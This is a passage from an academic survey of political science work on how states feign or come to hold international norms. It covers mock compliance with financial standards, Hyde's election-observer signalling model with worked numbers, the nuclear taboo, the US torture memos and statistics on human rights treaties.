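How much pressure the foreign audience can apply depends partly on how it judges states. Towns and Rumelili (2017), in *Taking the Pressure*, argue that states react to being ranked below others, and not only to the exposure of a gap between word and deed. Some norms rank states against each other, so that one can rise only if another falls. Others set a fixed standard that all can meet, and states that have met it are "largely off the hook". Towns and Rumelili leave systematic testing to later work, but the distinction suggests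 that if a standard requires only that a state have a human rights commission, a government can escape the pressure by setting up one that does nothing.

### Rules that companies at home would have to pay for

After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, international institutions blamed weak supervision and pressed governments, mainly in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, to adopt common standards for banking, company boards and financial disclosure. Andrew Walter, in *Governing Finance* (2008), found that the four countries responded with varying degrees of cosmetic or "mock" compliance. The crisis was so deep, and family ownership of companies so common, that real compliance would have been very expensive for the private sector and politically difficult for governments.

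A strict rule on bad loans, for example, forces banks to admit which borrowers cannot pay. In a slump this may show that the banks themselves are insolvent, and they may have to cut off companies that employ thousands of people. A finance ministry that needs foreign money can adopt the rule while its regulator quietly lets the banks roll the loans over.

Besides outside pressure to adopt the standard, Walter's account requires that compliance be burdensome for private firms and hard for outsiders to check. If the burden is light, firms have little reason to resist. If outsiders can easily check, the government gains nothing by pretending and has to comply or openly refuse. Publishing the central bank's reserves every month meets neither condition, because it costs companies little and a missing figure is obvious. A rule that boards must have independent directors meets both, because it threatens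 a family's control of its company and an investor in London can hardly tell whether the new director is the chairman's old friend.

An earlier working paper, *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004), reports that compliance varied considerably between countries and between standards. The differences between standards count against explaining mock compliance by a government's general attitude to foreign rules, because that attitude would lead it to treat all the standards alike. They are less useful for telling whether governments resisted standards because they were costly or because they fitted local practice poorly. The standards followed a Western, even Anglo-Saxon, model of finance, and family ownership made them both costly and foreign, so world society theorists could also cite these cases as support.

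The pretence seems to have lasted for some time. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, wrote that actors in the region "generally feign compliance", and warned that this lets distortions persist and build up. Carney proposes a compromise between international best practice and domestic politics, because governments would adopt it more fully.

### Why cheats invite election observers

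In October 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to send observers to his elections, and both refused. By 2006 international observers were attending more than 80% of national elections, including many held by leaders who meant to cheat. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, argues that honest leaders began inviting observers to signal their honesty, and dishonest leaders copied them.

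Powerful states, especially after the Cold War, offered aid, trade and prestige to countries that were becoming democratic, but they could not easily tell which leaders were serious. Hyde distinguishes true democrats, who do not cheat and who leave office if they lose, from pseudo-democrats, who hold elections but cheat when they need to and will not willingly leave office. A true democrat can invite observers at little risk. Once foreign governments notice that true democrats invite observers, they reward the practice, which gives pseudo-democrats a reason to invite them too, despite the risk of being caught cheating. Eventually foreign governments assume that any leader who refuses observers has something to hide. When Iran held its 2009 election without international observers, Barack Obama cited their absence as a reason nobody could say for certain what had happened at the polls.

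An appendix to the book models this as a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding office is worth 100 to any leader. An honest leader wins half the time, and cheating raises the chance to 90%. Inviting observers subtracts 2 from any leader's payoff because it infringes on sovereignty. Cheating subtracts 5 without observers and 12 when it has to be hidden from them, though they still detect it 80% of the time. Foreign donors pay a premium, A, to a winner whom the observers endorse.

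An honest leader can expect 0.5 × (100 + A) − 2 from inviting observers and 50 from refusing, so invites them if A is more than 4. A cheat can expect 0.9 × (100 + 0.2A) − 14 from inviting them and 85 from refusing, so invites them only if A is more than 50.

| Premium | True democrat: invite / refuse | Pseudo-democrat: invite / refuse | Who invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 / 50 | 76.4 / 85 | Nobody |
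| 20 | 58 / 50 | 79.6 / 85 | True democrats only |
| 60 | 78 / 50 | 86.8 / 85 | Both |

In general, true democrats invite observers when A > Y/p, where Y is the sovereignty cost and p is their chance of winning. Pseudo-democrats invite observers when A > (Y + c₁ − c₀) / (q(1 − r)), where c₁ and c₀ are the costs of cheating with and without observers, q is the chance of winning by cheating, and r is the chance that observers detect the cheating.

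With a premium of 20, only true democrats invite observers, so an invitation is enough to identify one. With a premium of 60, every leader invites them, and only the observers' report helps distinguish true democrats from pseudo-democrats. In a group of 1,000 leaders, 300 of them true democrats, 150 of the true democrats win and are endorsed. Of the 700 pseudo-democrats, 630 win by cheating, and the observers fail to catch 126 of them. An endorsed winner is therefore a true democrat 54% of the time (150/276).

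Hyde's proof seems to skip a condition. In the game, donors gain from accepting a result only if the winner is more likely than not to be a true democrat. The figures above only just meet this condition. If observers detected only half the cheats, 315 would be endorsed, an endorsed winner would be a true democrat only 32% of the time, and donors would do better to ignore endorsements. So imitation can continue indefinitely only if observers catch enough cheats for donors to keep relying on their endorsements.

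Observers also cannot be too good at catching cheats, or cheats will not invite them. If observers detected 90% of cheats, the premium needed to attract a pseudo-democrat would double to 100. Hyde argues that monitors who caught everyone would never have been invited to the worst elections, and that the norm now keeps cheats inviting observers by penalising refusal. The formal model leaves out this penalty. If a winner without an endorsement loses K, whether for refusing observers or for failing their inspection, an endorsement is worth A + K. With the premium still at 20, a penalty above 30 is enough to make the cheat invite observers.

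### How observation spread

Hyde tests the argument on 1,759 elections in 157 independent states between 1960 and 2006. Scholars widely cite Costa Rica's 1962 election as the first observed in a sovereign state. Observers attended fewer than five elections a year until the early 1970s, and the number rose sharply around 1990. Before 1989, almost all the governments that invited observers were allies of the United States, which fits the argument, since only allies could expect a reward for looking democratic. The exceptions were Nicaragua, which changed sides during the Cold War, and three non-aligned former British colonies.

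From 1970 to 1990, countries with observed elections were more democratic than the world average. The difference then disappeared, as we would expect if governments that cheat had begun inviting observers too. The share of elections preceded by fears of fraud stayed at around 40%, but by 2006 observers were attending nearly all of these suspect elections. Transitional governments, whose intentions are especially uncertain, had observers at 23% of their elections before 1988 and at all of them after 1995.

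The earliest cases fit this sequence less well. Batista's invitation came within a year of Costa Rica's first request, and the observed elections of the 1960s were held in countries about as democratic as the average. Some leaders evidently saw the advantage of faking the signal before it was established.

The evidence for the premium is also weaker than the evidence for uncertainty. Hyde uses the share of a country's aid that goes to democracy and governance as a rough measure of the reward on offer. For a hypothetical country with competitive elections that has never invited observers, raising that share from 0.3% to 23% raises the predicted chance of observation from 23% to 38%. Making the government's intentions uncertain, with the aid share still at 0.3%, raises it to 69%. Aid is a poor proxy for prestige, investment and other rewards a leader might want, so the modest effect is only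 weak evidence against the theory.

None of these figures shows a leader's motive. Judith Kelley's *Assessing the complex evolution of norms* also examines why countries invite monitors and still cheat, and Hyde reads Kelley as giving more weight to the search for legitimacy. Hyde accepts that some leaders may have internalised the norm but thinks it mostly unproductive to argue about which ones, since a leader can have both sincere and strategic reasons. Hyde's theory does imply a test, however. If powerful states stopped caring about democracy, pseudo-democrats should be the first to stop inviting observers.

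In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) suggest that governments with ties to autocratic powers, or with membership in authoritarian regional bodies, are more likely to host low-quality election monitors. Hosting them lets a leader who cheats comply with the norm on paper with less risk of detection. In the example above, observers who detected only 20% of cheats would endorse 504 of them alongside the 150 true democrats. Donors who can tell low-quality monitors from credible ones will ignore such an endorsement, but voters at home may not be able to tell the difference.

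### Whether performance becomes belief

Rulers who profess a norm they do not hold may be unable to control the consequences. Thomas Risse and his colleagues called this self-entrapment and relied on it to argue that a government's tactical concessions on human rights could be the start of real change. For example, if a minister tells donors that his government opposes torture, prisoners' lawyers can quote the statement.

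Frank Schimmelfennig made a similar argument about the European Union's eastern enlargement in *The Community Trap* (2001). Several member governments expected to lose from enlargement. But the Community had spent decades promising a Europe open to all its democracies, and supporters of enlargement used those promises to shame the reluctant members into going along. Schimmelfennig argues that this entrapment changed the governments' behaviour without changing how they saw their interests.

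Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, calls a related effect the civilising force of hypocrisy. When people publicly ask for something that serves their own interests, they usually have to justify it on grounds that sound impartial. To be convincing, they have to choose a principle that does not fit their interests too neatly, and they cannot easily abandon it when it later goes against them. The result can be fairer even if everyone is as selfish as before. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster also considers the bolder idea that people who keep praising the common good will eventually come to care about it, but he treats this as a psychological claim that may be false.

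A state could also come to hold a norm through people who already believe in it. Meyer and colleagues point out that environmental protection agencies, which many states set up under world pressure, foster engineering firms, planning bodies and activist groups. Even an agency created for show has to hire staff, and the people who apply may well care about protecting the environment. Where a government resists a world model, local groups can still invoke that model, with help from abroad.

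An election can remove a leader who was only performing a norm. President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia agreed to foreign observers in 1991, under pressure from lenders, trade unions and the opposition. Hyde recounts that Kaunda's government arrested opponents, sacked newspaper editors and ran a full-page advertisement accusing the observers of conspiring against him. He lost and, to general surprise, stepped down. Hyde gives him as an example of a leader who may have changed while in office. Perhaps he had, but his departure is weak evidence of it, because a president who has just lost in front of foreign observers has fewer ways to stay in power.

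Sceptics argue that ritual relieves the pressure that might have produced real change. Nils Brunsson, the Swedish organisation theorist and author of *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), holds that talk can make the matching action less likely. An audience that has heard the right speech or seen the right law passed is partly satisfied and turns to something else. Campaigners have limited money and attention, and they can present a new human rights commission as a victory in their annual report. Meyer and colleagues expect something like this on their island, where repeated failure leads to cynicism whose main result is "still more planning and reform". Governments also get better at appearing to comply. Hyde finds that as election observers improved, leaders moved from stuffing ballot boxes to less direct methods such as biased media coverage, though she counts this as progress because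 the less visible methods are also less certain to work.

If entrapment is right, governments' conduct should gradually move closer to what they say. Ministers should move from rejecting the norm to disputing particular cases, and find it harder to say one thing abroad and another at home. If ritual compliance relieves the pressure to change, criticism should fade after each concession while conduct stays much the same, and the government should meet renewed criticism with another token concession, such as a new committee. The claim that performance becomes belief requires more than entrapment does, because officials should also keep to the norm after outside scrutiny ends and object when their own government breaks it. If the gap between words and conduct narrows under scrutiny, that is evidence against the sceptics, but it could narrow simply because the monitors have improved.

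Believers in entrapment and sceptics may both be right, but about different countries. Entrapment needs courts, newspapers or an opposition that can use a government's words against it, and not every country has them. Neither side says how long entrapment should take. Unless they agree beforehand on how long to wait and what evidence to count, believers can always say that change needs more time, and sceptics can dismiss any improvement as a more convincing performance.

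## What officials say in private and in public

One way to assess the dispute over entrapment is to compare what officials tell the public with what they tell one another. A minister who praises a norm abroad but calls it a nuisance in cabinet is praising it for show. If she also defends it in cabinet and loses influence by doing so, she probably believes in it. Researchers can sometimes make this comparison using archives, memoirs, interviews and recordings, but these usually become available decades later and are incomplete.

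### Chinese diplomats in arms control bodies

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, asked why China took on more and more arms control commitments between 1980 and 2000, even though in his view they did not increase its relative power and sometimes reduced it. China was new to arms control bodies and had inherited a hard, power-based view of security from the Mao years, so a change of outlook should have been easier to see there than elsewhere. The book draws on more than 120 interviews with Chinese, North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners, according to a French review by Ambrosetti (2010). Johnston matched his three mechanisms (mimicking, social influence and persuasion) to different cases.

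The example of mimicking is China's conduct at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which it joined in 1980. Chinese delegates began to write working papers as other delegations did, and they replaced set-piece denunciations with technical argument. At home, the foreign ministry built up a group of arms control specialists, who competed with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment and eventually came to coordinate policy. In 1997 the ministry created a separate arms control department. The sign of mimicking is that China borrowed other delegations' procedures. This did not require officials to think better of disarmament, but a growing number of them now had careers that depended on China staying in the talks.

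Johnston's evidence for social influence comes from two 1996 agreements, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and a revised protocol on landmines. Both hurt the Chinese army, which wanted to finish its nuclear programme and made money selling mines. Johnston looked for signs that negotiators worried about China's image and made concessions because of criticism, without being bribed or threatened. Chinese diplomats sought compromises that would spare their country condemnation, especially after non-Western governments criticised its nuclear tests between 1993 and 1996. Johnston thinks material interest cannot explain these concessions. A sceptic would point out that China finished its tests before it signed the treaty and had not ratified it by the time the book came out.

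Persuasion is the hardest of the three to show. Johnston's case is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a loose security body in the Asia-Pacific that promotes "common security", the idea that a state is safer when its neighbours feel safe too. In an earlier chapter on the forum, *Socialization in International Institutions*, he argues that a researcher claiming persuasion would have to establish four things:

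- The forum was a setting where persuasion could plausibly happen.
- After taking part, officials' reasons for participating had moved towards the forum's own.
- Their conduct then changed in ways that fitted the new reasons.
- Rewards and threats were absent and played no part in the decision.

Johnston also expects officials to become more comfortable with the forum even as its work becomes more intrusive, whereas a suspicious government would become less comfortable.

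He then sets out what rival theories predict. If China wanted only to balance American power, all the relevant officials should have seen the forum as a tool for that purpose and had little to argue about. If China was responding to incentives, a researcher should be able to find either those incentives or signs that China had learned that taking part had no drawbacks. If persuasion was at work, the officials with the most exposure to the forum should have been its keenest supporters. These predictions are good because they concern who argues for what inside the government, which diplomats' speeches seldom reveal. One senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that before joining, China did not know what its interests were on many regional security questions, because nobody had ever had to research them. That fits persuasion, but officials can learn facts, such as that foreign military observers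 are harmless, without changing their goals.

Johnston concludes that the forum did persuade Chinese officials. Ambrosetti finds this the least convincing of the cases, because it relies on official statements and media coverage and because Johnston struggles to rule out that Chinese leaders wanted a counterweight to American pressure. Other observers at the time took a similar view, including the Japanese scholar Masashi Nishihara, who thought China had simply concluded it could pursue its interests better from inside the forum (cited by Goldstein in the same volume as Johnston's chapter). Diplomats who attend a forum for years will pick up its vocabulary even if they disagree with it, so Johnston's second condition is much easier to meet than it looks.

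Ambrosetti also objects to Johnston's distinction between status and material power, since a good reputation helps a government get things it wants, and power partly determines whose disapproval matters. This objection weakens the claim that interest cannot explain the concessions of 1996, though criticism could still have produced them.

The interviews also have limits. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston held them anonymously between 1996 and 2001 and that secrecy surrounds Chinese security policy. Other scholars therefore cannot go back to the same people. Diplomats who had fought the army for a concession also had a motive to present themselves to a Harvard professor as reasonable internationalists. Talking to their foreign counterparts is a partial check, and so are the cases where criticism failed to change Chinese policy. In the same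 period China refused to join the Ottawa treaty banning landmines and resisted appeals over human rights, so Johnston cannot be relying on a general Chinese wish to be liked. His evidence seems strong that officials copied procedure, fairly good that they were sensitive to criticism, and weak that they changed their minds.

### American records on nuclear weapons

The United States has released far more of its records than China has. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald used these American records, along with memoirs and interviews, to study why American presidents have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Her 1999 article and her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) cover the bombing of Japan, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Gulf War of 1991. For each decision, a researcher can ask whether officials rejected nuclear weapons as wrong,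 rejected them as useless or too risky, or never raised the option.

During the Korean War, Harry Truman felt revulsion at using the bomb again, but his military advisers also saw few good targets and wanted to keep a small stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Either his revulsion or these military concerns might have been enough to prevent its use. Dwight Eisenhower had fewer qualms. In early 1953 he suggested to his National Security Council that tactical nuclear weapons might suit the area around Kaesong. According to the minutes of a later meeting, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on nuclear weapons would have to be destroyed.

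That is excellent evidence that a norm existed, because it comes from two people who wanted to be rid of it. It is also evidence that neither of them had internalised it, since they saw the taboo as a fact about allies and the public that they had to plan around. Tannenwald's account allows for this, because she argues that the taboo affected presidents through public and world opinion as well as personal conviction.

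A researcher could easily misclassify several moments in the Vietnam records. In 1966, four physicists who advised the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote a secret study of tactical nuclear weapons. They argued on military grounds that the enemy offered few targets worth a bomb and that American bases would be very exposed if the other side obtained such weapons. Dyson later said they took on the study because an acquaintance with Pentagon connections had alarmed them by talking of throwing in a nuclear weapon now and then. Anyone who read only the study would conclude that the physicists thought the option useless, and would miss that they had at least partly feared it from the start and had chosen the argument most likely to persuade generals.

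In early 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, William Westmoreland, began planning for possible nuclear use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Washington told him to stop, and he wrote in his memoirs that officials there feared the press would find out. In April 1972 a White House tape recorded Richard Nixon saying he would rather use the nuclear bomb than a lesser option. Henry Kissinger replied that this "would just be too much". Even with the recording, we cannot tell whether Kissinger thought it would be wrong or foolish.

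Tannenwald argues that in 1945 the burden of making the case fell on those in Washington who opposed using nuclear weapons, but by 1991 it would have fallen on anyone who wanted to use them. She concludes that fear of retaliation and the weapons' lack of military usefulness cannot fully explain their non-use without the taboo. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers the weaker word "tradition" and gives more weight to leaders' concern for their reputation. The documents do not settle this dispute, partly because a president who feared for his country's reputation and one who shared the world's horror at nuclear weapons would both tell their advisers that the world would never forgive them.

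### When the record is silent

Winston Churchill wrote after the war that whether to use the atomic bomb on Japan had never been an issue among the leaders who decided. In 1991 the leaders around George H. W. Bush also spent very little time on whether to use nuclear weapons, but they assumed that they would not. Little debate despite opposite assumptions is what we would expect if people stop debating whatever they take for granted.

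But people also do not debate matters that do not concern them. The cabinet of a landlocked country, for example, does not discuss whaling. If a government never discusses using chemical weapons, its ministers may find the idea unthinkable, or the country may have no chemical weapons to use.

Officials' silence about a forbidden option is stronger evidence that they have internalised the norm when the option was available and would have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minutes are silent in 90% of cases where officials have internalised the norm. If the option is useless, the minutes might also be silent in 90% of cases where they have not, so silence would not distinguish the two. If the option is available and tempting, officials without the norm should usually bring it up, and their minutes might be silent only 20% of the time. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely with internalisation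 as without it, and it raises a 30% initial probability of internalisation to about 66%. A researcher therefore has to show that the option was tempting, and military historians disagree about whether nuclear weapons were in Korea or Vietnam.

Ministers' silence about an option is more striking if they went through every other one, including ugly ones. It also helps to find an occasion when somebody did bring the option up, and to see whether colleagues were shocked or asked for an estimate of the cost. Lower-ranking officials may have studied an option that ministers never discussed. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1991, recalled in his memoirs that the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked for an analysis of how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to damage an Iraqi division. Powell's staff found that it would take a large number. Powell showed Cheney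 the analysis and then had it destroyed, so historians know of it only because he mentioned it.

In *Norm Internalisation Revisited* (2020), the political scientist Lucrecia García Iommi objected to the assumption behind this reasoning, that people stop discussing a norm once they have internalised it. She argues that they go on contesting it. This seems right, since lawyers in countries where people abhor murder still argue about what counts as murder, because the answer matters. A record full of argument therefore does not prove that officials reject a norm.

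If silence and argument are both compatible with internalisation, as her point suggests, then neither alone can count as evidence against it. Researchers can instead look at what the officials who argue take for granted. Officials who dispute whether a particular prisoner's treatment is torture may all assume that torture is forbidden, while officials who ask whether the ban is worth keeping do not treat it as settled. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who study contested norms, similarly distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, and they expect mainly the second kind to weaken the norm.

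### Excuses as evidence

Public speech is much easier to collect than private speech, and the International Court of Justice gave an influential account of how to interpret public speech in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed the Contra rebels and mined Nicaraguan harbours, and claimed to be acting in collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador and other neighbours. The judges rejected that claim. They also had to decide whether a customary rule against using force could exist when states break it so often.

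A rule of customary international law requires a general practice among states and a belief that the law obliges them to follow it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that the practice need not be perfect, as long as states generally treat departures from the rule as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. If a state breaks a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, this serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception applies. The United States pleaded self-defence, and so accepted that it needed an exception to the ban on the use of force.

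This works well for the judges' question of whether states in general regard the rule as law, but it is much less useful for telling whether a given government believes in it. An excuse shows that the speaker expects the audience to care about the norm, and a government can expect that without believing in the norm itself. Here, the United States had already walked out of the proceedings, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

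Some excuses are better evidence than others that a government has internalised a norm. If a government believes its own excuse, we would expect it to accept the same excuse from a rival in the same position, offer it to its own officials as well as to foreigners, and stop using it when the facts behind it no longer hold. An apology that comes with compensation or a prosecution is even stronger evidence, because the government has given something up.

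### Scoring a norm from the outside

Political scientists have tried to turn such readings into scales. In *Understanding the Domestic Impact of International Norms* (2000), Andrew Cortell and James Davis proposed one for domestic salience, the weight that an international norm carries in a country's own politics. They look first at national debate, then at institutions, then at policy. A norm that nobody at home invokes is not salient. Salience is low when people appeal to the norm in debate but it has little effect on institutions or policy, and moderate when it has produced some change but still faces strong competing rules and habits. Salience is high when the norm's requirements are largely uncontroversial and officials have to justify any departure from them.

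The order of the steps is useful because talk usually comes first and takes the least effort. A country scores low if no agency has changed its procedures, however often its ministers, opposition parties and newspapers cite the norm. High scores are less informative, since a state can create institutions for show, as governments did with the human rights commissions and environment ministries described earlier.

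Deitelhoff and Zimmermann look at the norm across all states. In *Norms under Challenge* (2019) they measure its robustness by four indicators:

- concordance, or how far states accept the norm in what they say
- third-party reactions, or whether other states object when one breaks it
- compliance
- implementation in domestic law and procedure

The first two indicators concern speech and the others concern conduct. The distinction matters because states can follow a norm less while still praising it, and a few loud critics can attack a norm that most states quietly observe. Third-party reactions are often the most revealing indicator, since a government that criticises an ally for a breach gives up something, while one that criticises an enemy may welcome the chance.

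A government can also use a norm's own language to resist it. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, identifies four forms of this resistance. Roughly, a government can talk as if the norm did not exist (norm disregard), describe events so that the norm seems not to apply (norm avoidance), exploit an ambiguity in the norm's definition (norm interpretation), or display support for the norm while refusing to comply (norm signalling). Dixon traces a sequence of such adaptations over six decades in Turkey's official account of the Armenian Genocide since the Second World War.

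Turkish official statements changed considerably later in that period. In April 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, offered condolences to the descendants of Armenians who had died in 1915, which earlier leaders had not done, but he did not call the deaths genocide. The warmer language could reflect steady progress towards the norm. Dixon's scheme suggests instead that the government learned more about what the norm's supporters wanted to hear and gave them as much as it could without conceding the main point. Both could be true of different officials. The scheme also implies that a government's growing skill in using a norm's language is poor evidence of internalisation, because resisting the norm effectively takes the same skill.

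### The American memos on torture

The legal memos American officials wrote about interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a hard test for all of these methods. The United States was a party to the Convention against Torture, and torture abroad had been a federal crime for Americans since 1994. In 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to use harsh interrogation techniques on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah. It asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch, whether that would be legal.

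On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed a 50-page opinion that his deputy John Yoo had largely written. They argued that physical pain was torture only if it matched the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental suffering was torture only if it lasted for months or years. They took the wording about organ failure from statutes on medical benefits that had nothing to do with torture. They also argued that the president's powers as commander in chief might override the ban. In a second opinion that day, Bybee approved ten methods for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. Bybee accepted that this was a threat of imminent death, which the statute specifically mentions, but said that it was not torture unless it caused prolonged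 mental harm.

There is a good case that these memos prove the norm had influence. A government that cared nothing for the ban would have ordered the interrogations without 50 pages of argument. The memos were also secret, so their purpose cannot have been to impress foreign governments. CIA lawyers had worried enough about prosecution to draft a request for an advance promise that nobody would face charges, which the Justice Department would not give. The law even affected the list of methods. The CIA originally proposed mock burial, which was left off the approved list.

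The argument that the opinions were a performance starts with their weak reasoning. Bybee and Yoo wrote about the limits of presidential power without discussing *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the leading Supreme Court decision on the subject. Lawyers trying to find the right answer would have addressed the best argument against their position. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003 and withdrew the main opinion the next year, recalled in *The Terror Presidency* that people at the CIA saw such opinions as a "golden shield" against prosecution. At the end of 2004 the office published a replacement that opened by calling torture abhorrent and dropped the line about organ failure. In a footnote, its author, Daniel Levin, wrote that he did not believe the office's earlier conclusions about particular treatment would have been different under the new standard. The office had improved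 its definition of torture without changing which methods it approved, which is a very clear example of ritual compliance.

Both readings are right, because they answer different questions. The memos show that the ban on torture was so much a part of American law that interrogators would not act without legal cover, but not that the lawyers, or the officials who wanted the answer, thought torture was wrong. In Hurd's terms, fear of a prosecutor is coercion, even when the prosecutor works for the same government.

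Alberto Mora, the navy's general counsel, provides better evidence of conviction elsewhere in the same government, because he had no public audience and was opposing his own superiors. In December 2002 he learned how interrogators were treating a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. He argued inside the Pentagon that the treatment was unlawful and contrary to American values, and in January 2003 he threatened to put his objections in a signed memo. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, suspended his authorisation of the harshest methods the same day.

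Public statements revealed almost none of this. On 26 June 2003, while the CIA was running its interrogation programme, George W. Bush said that the United States was committed to eliminating torture worldwide and was "leading this fight by example". The United States would have scored well that day on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's measure of concordance, and the norm would have looked highly salient on Cortell and Davis's scale. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, even the narrow definition of torture counts as support for the rule. A government can therefore score highly on measures based on public speech while its officials torture people.

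The statement did, however, make CIA leaders fear that the White House was disowning the programme, Senate investigators reported in 2014. They asked the White House to confirm its support, and senior officials did so in July 2003. This looks like the start of the entrapment that Risse and his colleagues described, but it went no further at that point because the people who noticed the contradiction had security clearances and wanted reassurance. The pressure grew much greater after newspapers published the main opinion in June 2004.

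### When private and public reasons differ

Private reasons can match public ones or differ from them in either direction.

| Reasons in private | Reasons in public | Likeliest reading | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm | The norm | Officials hold the norm | They are playing the role expected of them, or writing for historians |
| Interest | The norm | Officials are performing | They believe in the norm but use hard-headed arguments to win over colleagues |
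| The norm | Interest or threats | Officials hold the norm and hide it | They think the option useless and call it immoral to end the discussion |
| Interest | Interest | Officials do not hold the norm | The norm is so settled that nobody mentions it |

The Gulf War came close to the odd-sounding case in the third row. Bush had privately decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His secretary of state, James Baker, wrote in his memoirs that he deliberately led the Iraqis to think it might. Anyone judging by the public threat would have thought the administration less restrained than it was.

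Officials also have an audience when they speak in private. In a meeting about war, they want to look tough and practical to their colleagues, and they know that minutes leak, so they probably voice moral objections less often than they feel them. Suppose that 40% of officials who have internalised a norm would voice a moral objection, and that 5% of the others would do so for other reasons. Starting again from a 30% chance that an official holds the norm, hearing the objection raises that chance to 77%, while not hearing it lowers the chance only to 21%. A purely practical discussion is thus weak evidence against internalisation, and historians who count moral arguments in the minutes will tend to underestimate how many officials believed in the norm.

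Comparing what officials say in private and in public is usually more informative when the two differ. If a minister tells donors one thing and her staff the opposite, the public reason is probably not the real one, although her staff may not be hearing the real one either. If she tells both the same thing, she may be sincere or just keeping to the official line. An observer can learn more from an occasion when she made the moral argument even though a practical one would have served her better.

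## What treaty statistics show

Archives and interviews cover a few decisions by a few governments. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also compared the human rights records of governments that ratified a human rights treaty with those of governments that did not, covering nearly every state. These studies use the date of ratification and a yearly score for each government's conduct, and do not examine its private reasons.

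Each observation is usually a country-year, so Chile in 1988 is one observation and Chile in 1989 is another. Coders give each country-year a numerical score for conduct, based mostly on the wording of annual human rights reports by the US State Department or Amnesty International. Researchers then compare country-years with and without ratification, holding constant other influences on repression, such as wealth, democracy, population and civil war.

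Hurd argued that compliance rates cannot show why states comply. Even a perfect estimate of a treaty's effect could not show this, because a treaty that improved conduct might have done so by convincing ministers or by making them fear their own courts. Treaty statistics are better for testing claims about governments in general, such as the claim that states ratify only what they intend to carry out.

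### Ratifiers who behave no better

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) was an influential early test of that claim. Its data cover 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. The torture scores run from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant) and exist only for 1985 to 1998. They omit the United States because they are based on State Department reports, which do not cover it.

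The simple averages for torture are already discouraging.

| Treaty | Average torture score, ratifiers | Average torture score, others |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Torture | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of that convention (optional, lets other states complain) | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| Inter-American torture convention | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | 2.99 | 2.65 |

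Parties to the UN convention scored 0.06 points better than other states, and parties to the two regional treaties scored worse than their neighbours. Only the states that accepted the optional clause were clearly gentler.

Hathaway then asked whether countries that ratified treaties behaved better than their wealth, politics and past conduct would predict. She measured ratification by the number of years since it took place, because any effect might build up slowly. No worldwide treaty was reliably associated with better conduct. Ratifying the Genocide Convention was associated with significantly worse conduct when the model gave each country its own baseline. Such a model mainly compares each country with its own past. The Convention against Torture was associated with significantly worse conduct only without these baselines, so that result may reflect which countries joined more than what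 they did afterwards. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on genocide, civil liberties and women in parliament, but worse on torture.

Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty also declares a position, and that governments get credit for the declaration where nobody checks what they do. They can then ratify a treaty instead of making more difficult reforms. She does not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse. Abusive governments may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

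### Empty promises and foreign links

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. Their score combines political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and here 5 is the best mark. Leaving out some detail, they estimated:

conduct this year = a + b₁ × (conduct last year) + b₂ × (treaties ratified, from 0 to 6) + b₃ × (links to international non-governmental organisations) + b₄ × (controls) + error

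Links were measured by counting the international organisations to which a country's citizens belonged. The treaty coefficient, b₂, was −0.069, so states that had ratified more treaties behaved worse. The size of the coefficient is hard to interpret by itself, because the method (an ordered probit) assumes an unseen continuous level of repression and estimates the cut-off points between the five marks. Predicted probabilities are easier to interpret. For an average autocracy with a typical number of links, the predicted chance of "widespread" repression, the middle mark, rises from 28% with no treaties to 42% with all six. For a democracy, it rises from 18% to 30%.

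Links to foreign organisations, by contrast, are associated with less repression. An autocracy that has ratified all six treaties has a 46% chance of widespread repression if it has no such links and a 37% chance if it has many. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a paradox of empty promises, in which governments ratify for show but thereby strengthen norms that activists can use against them.

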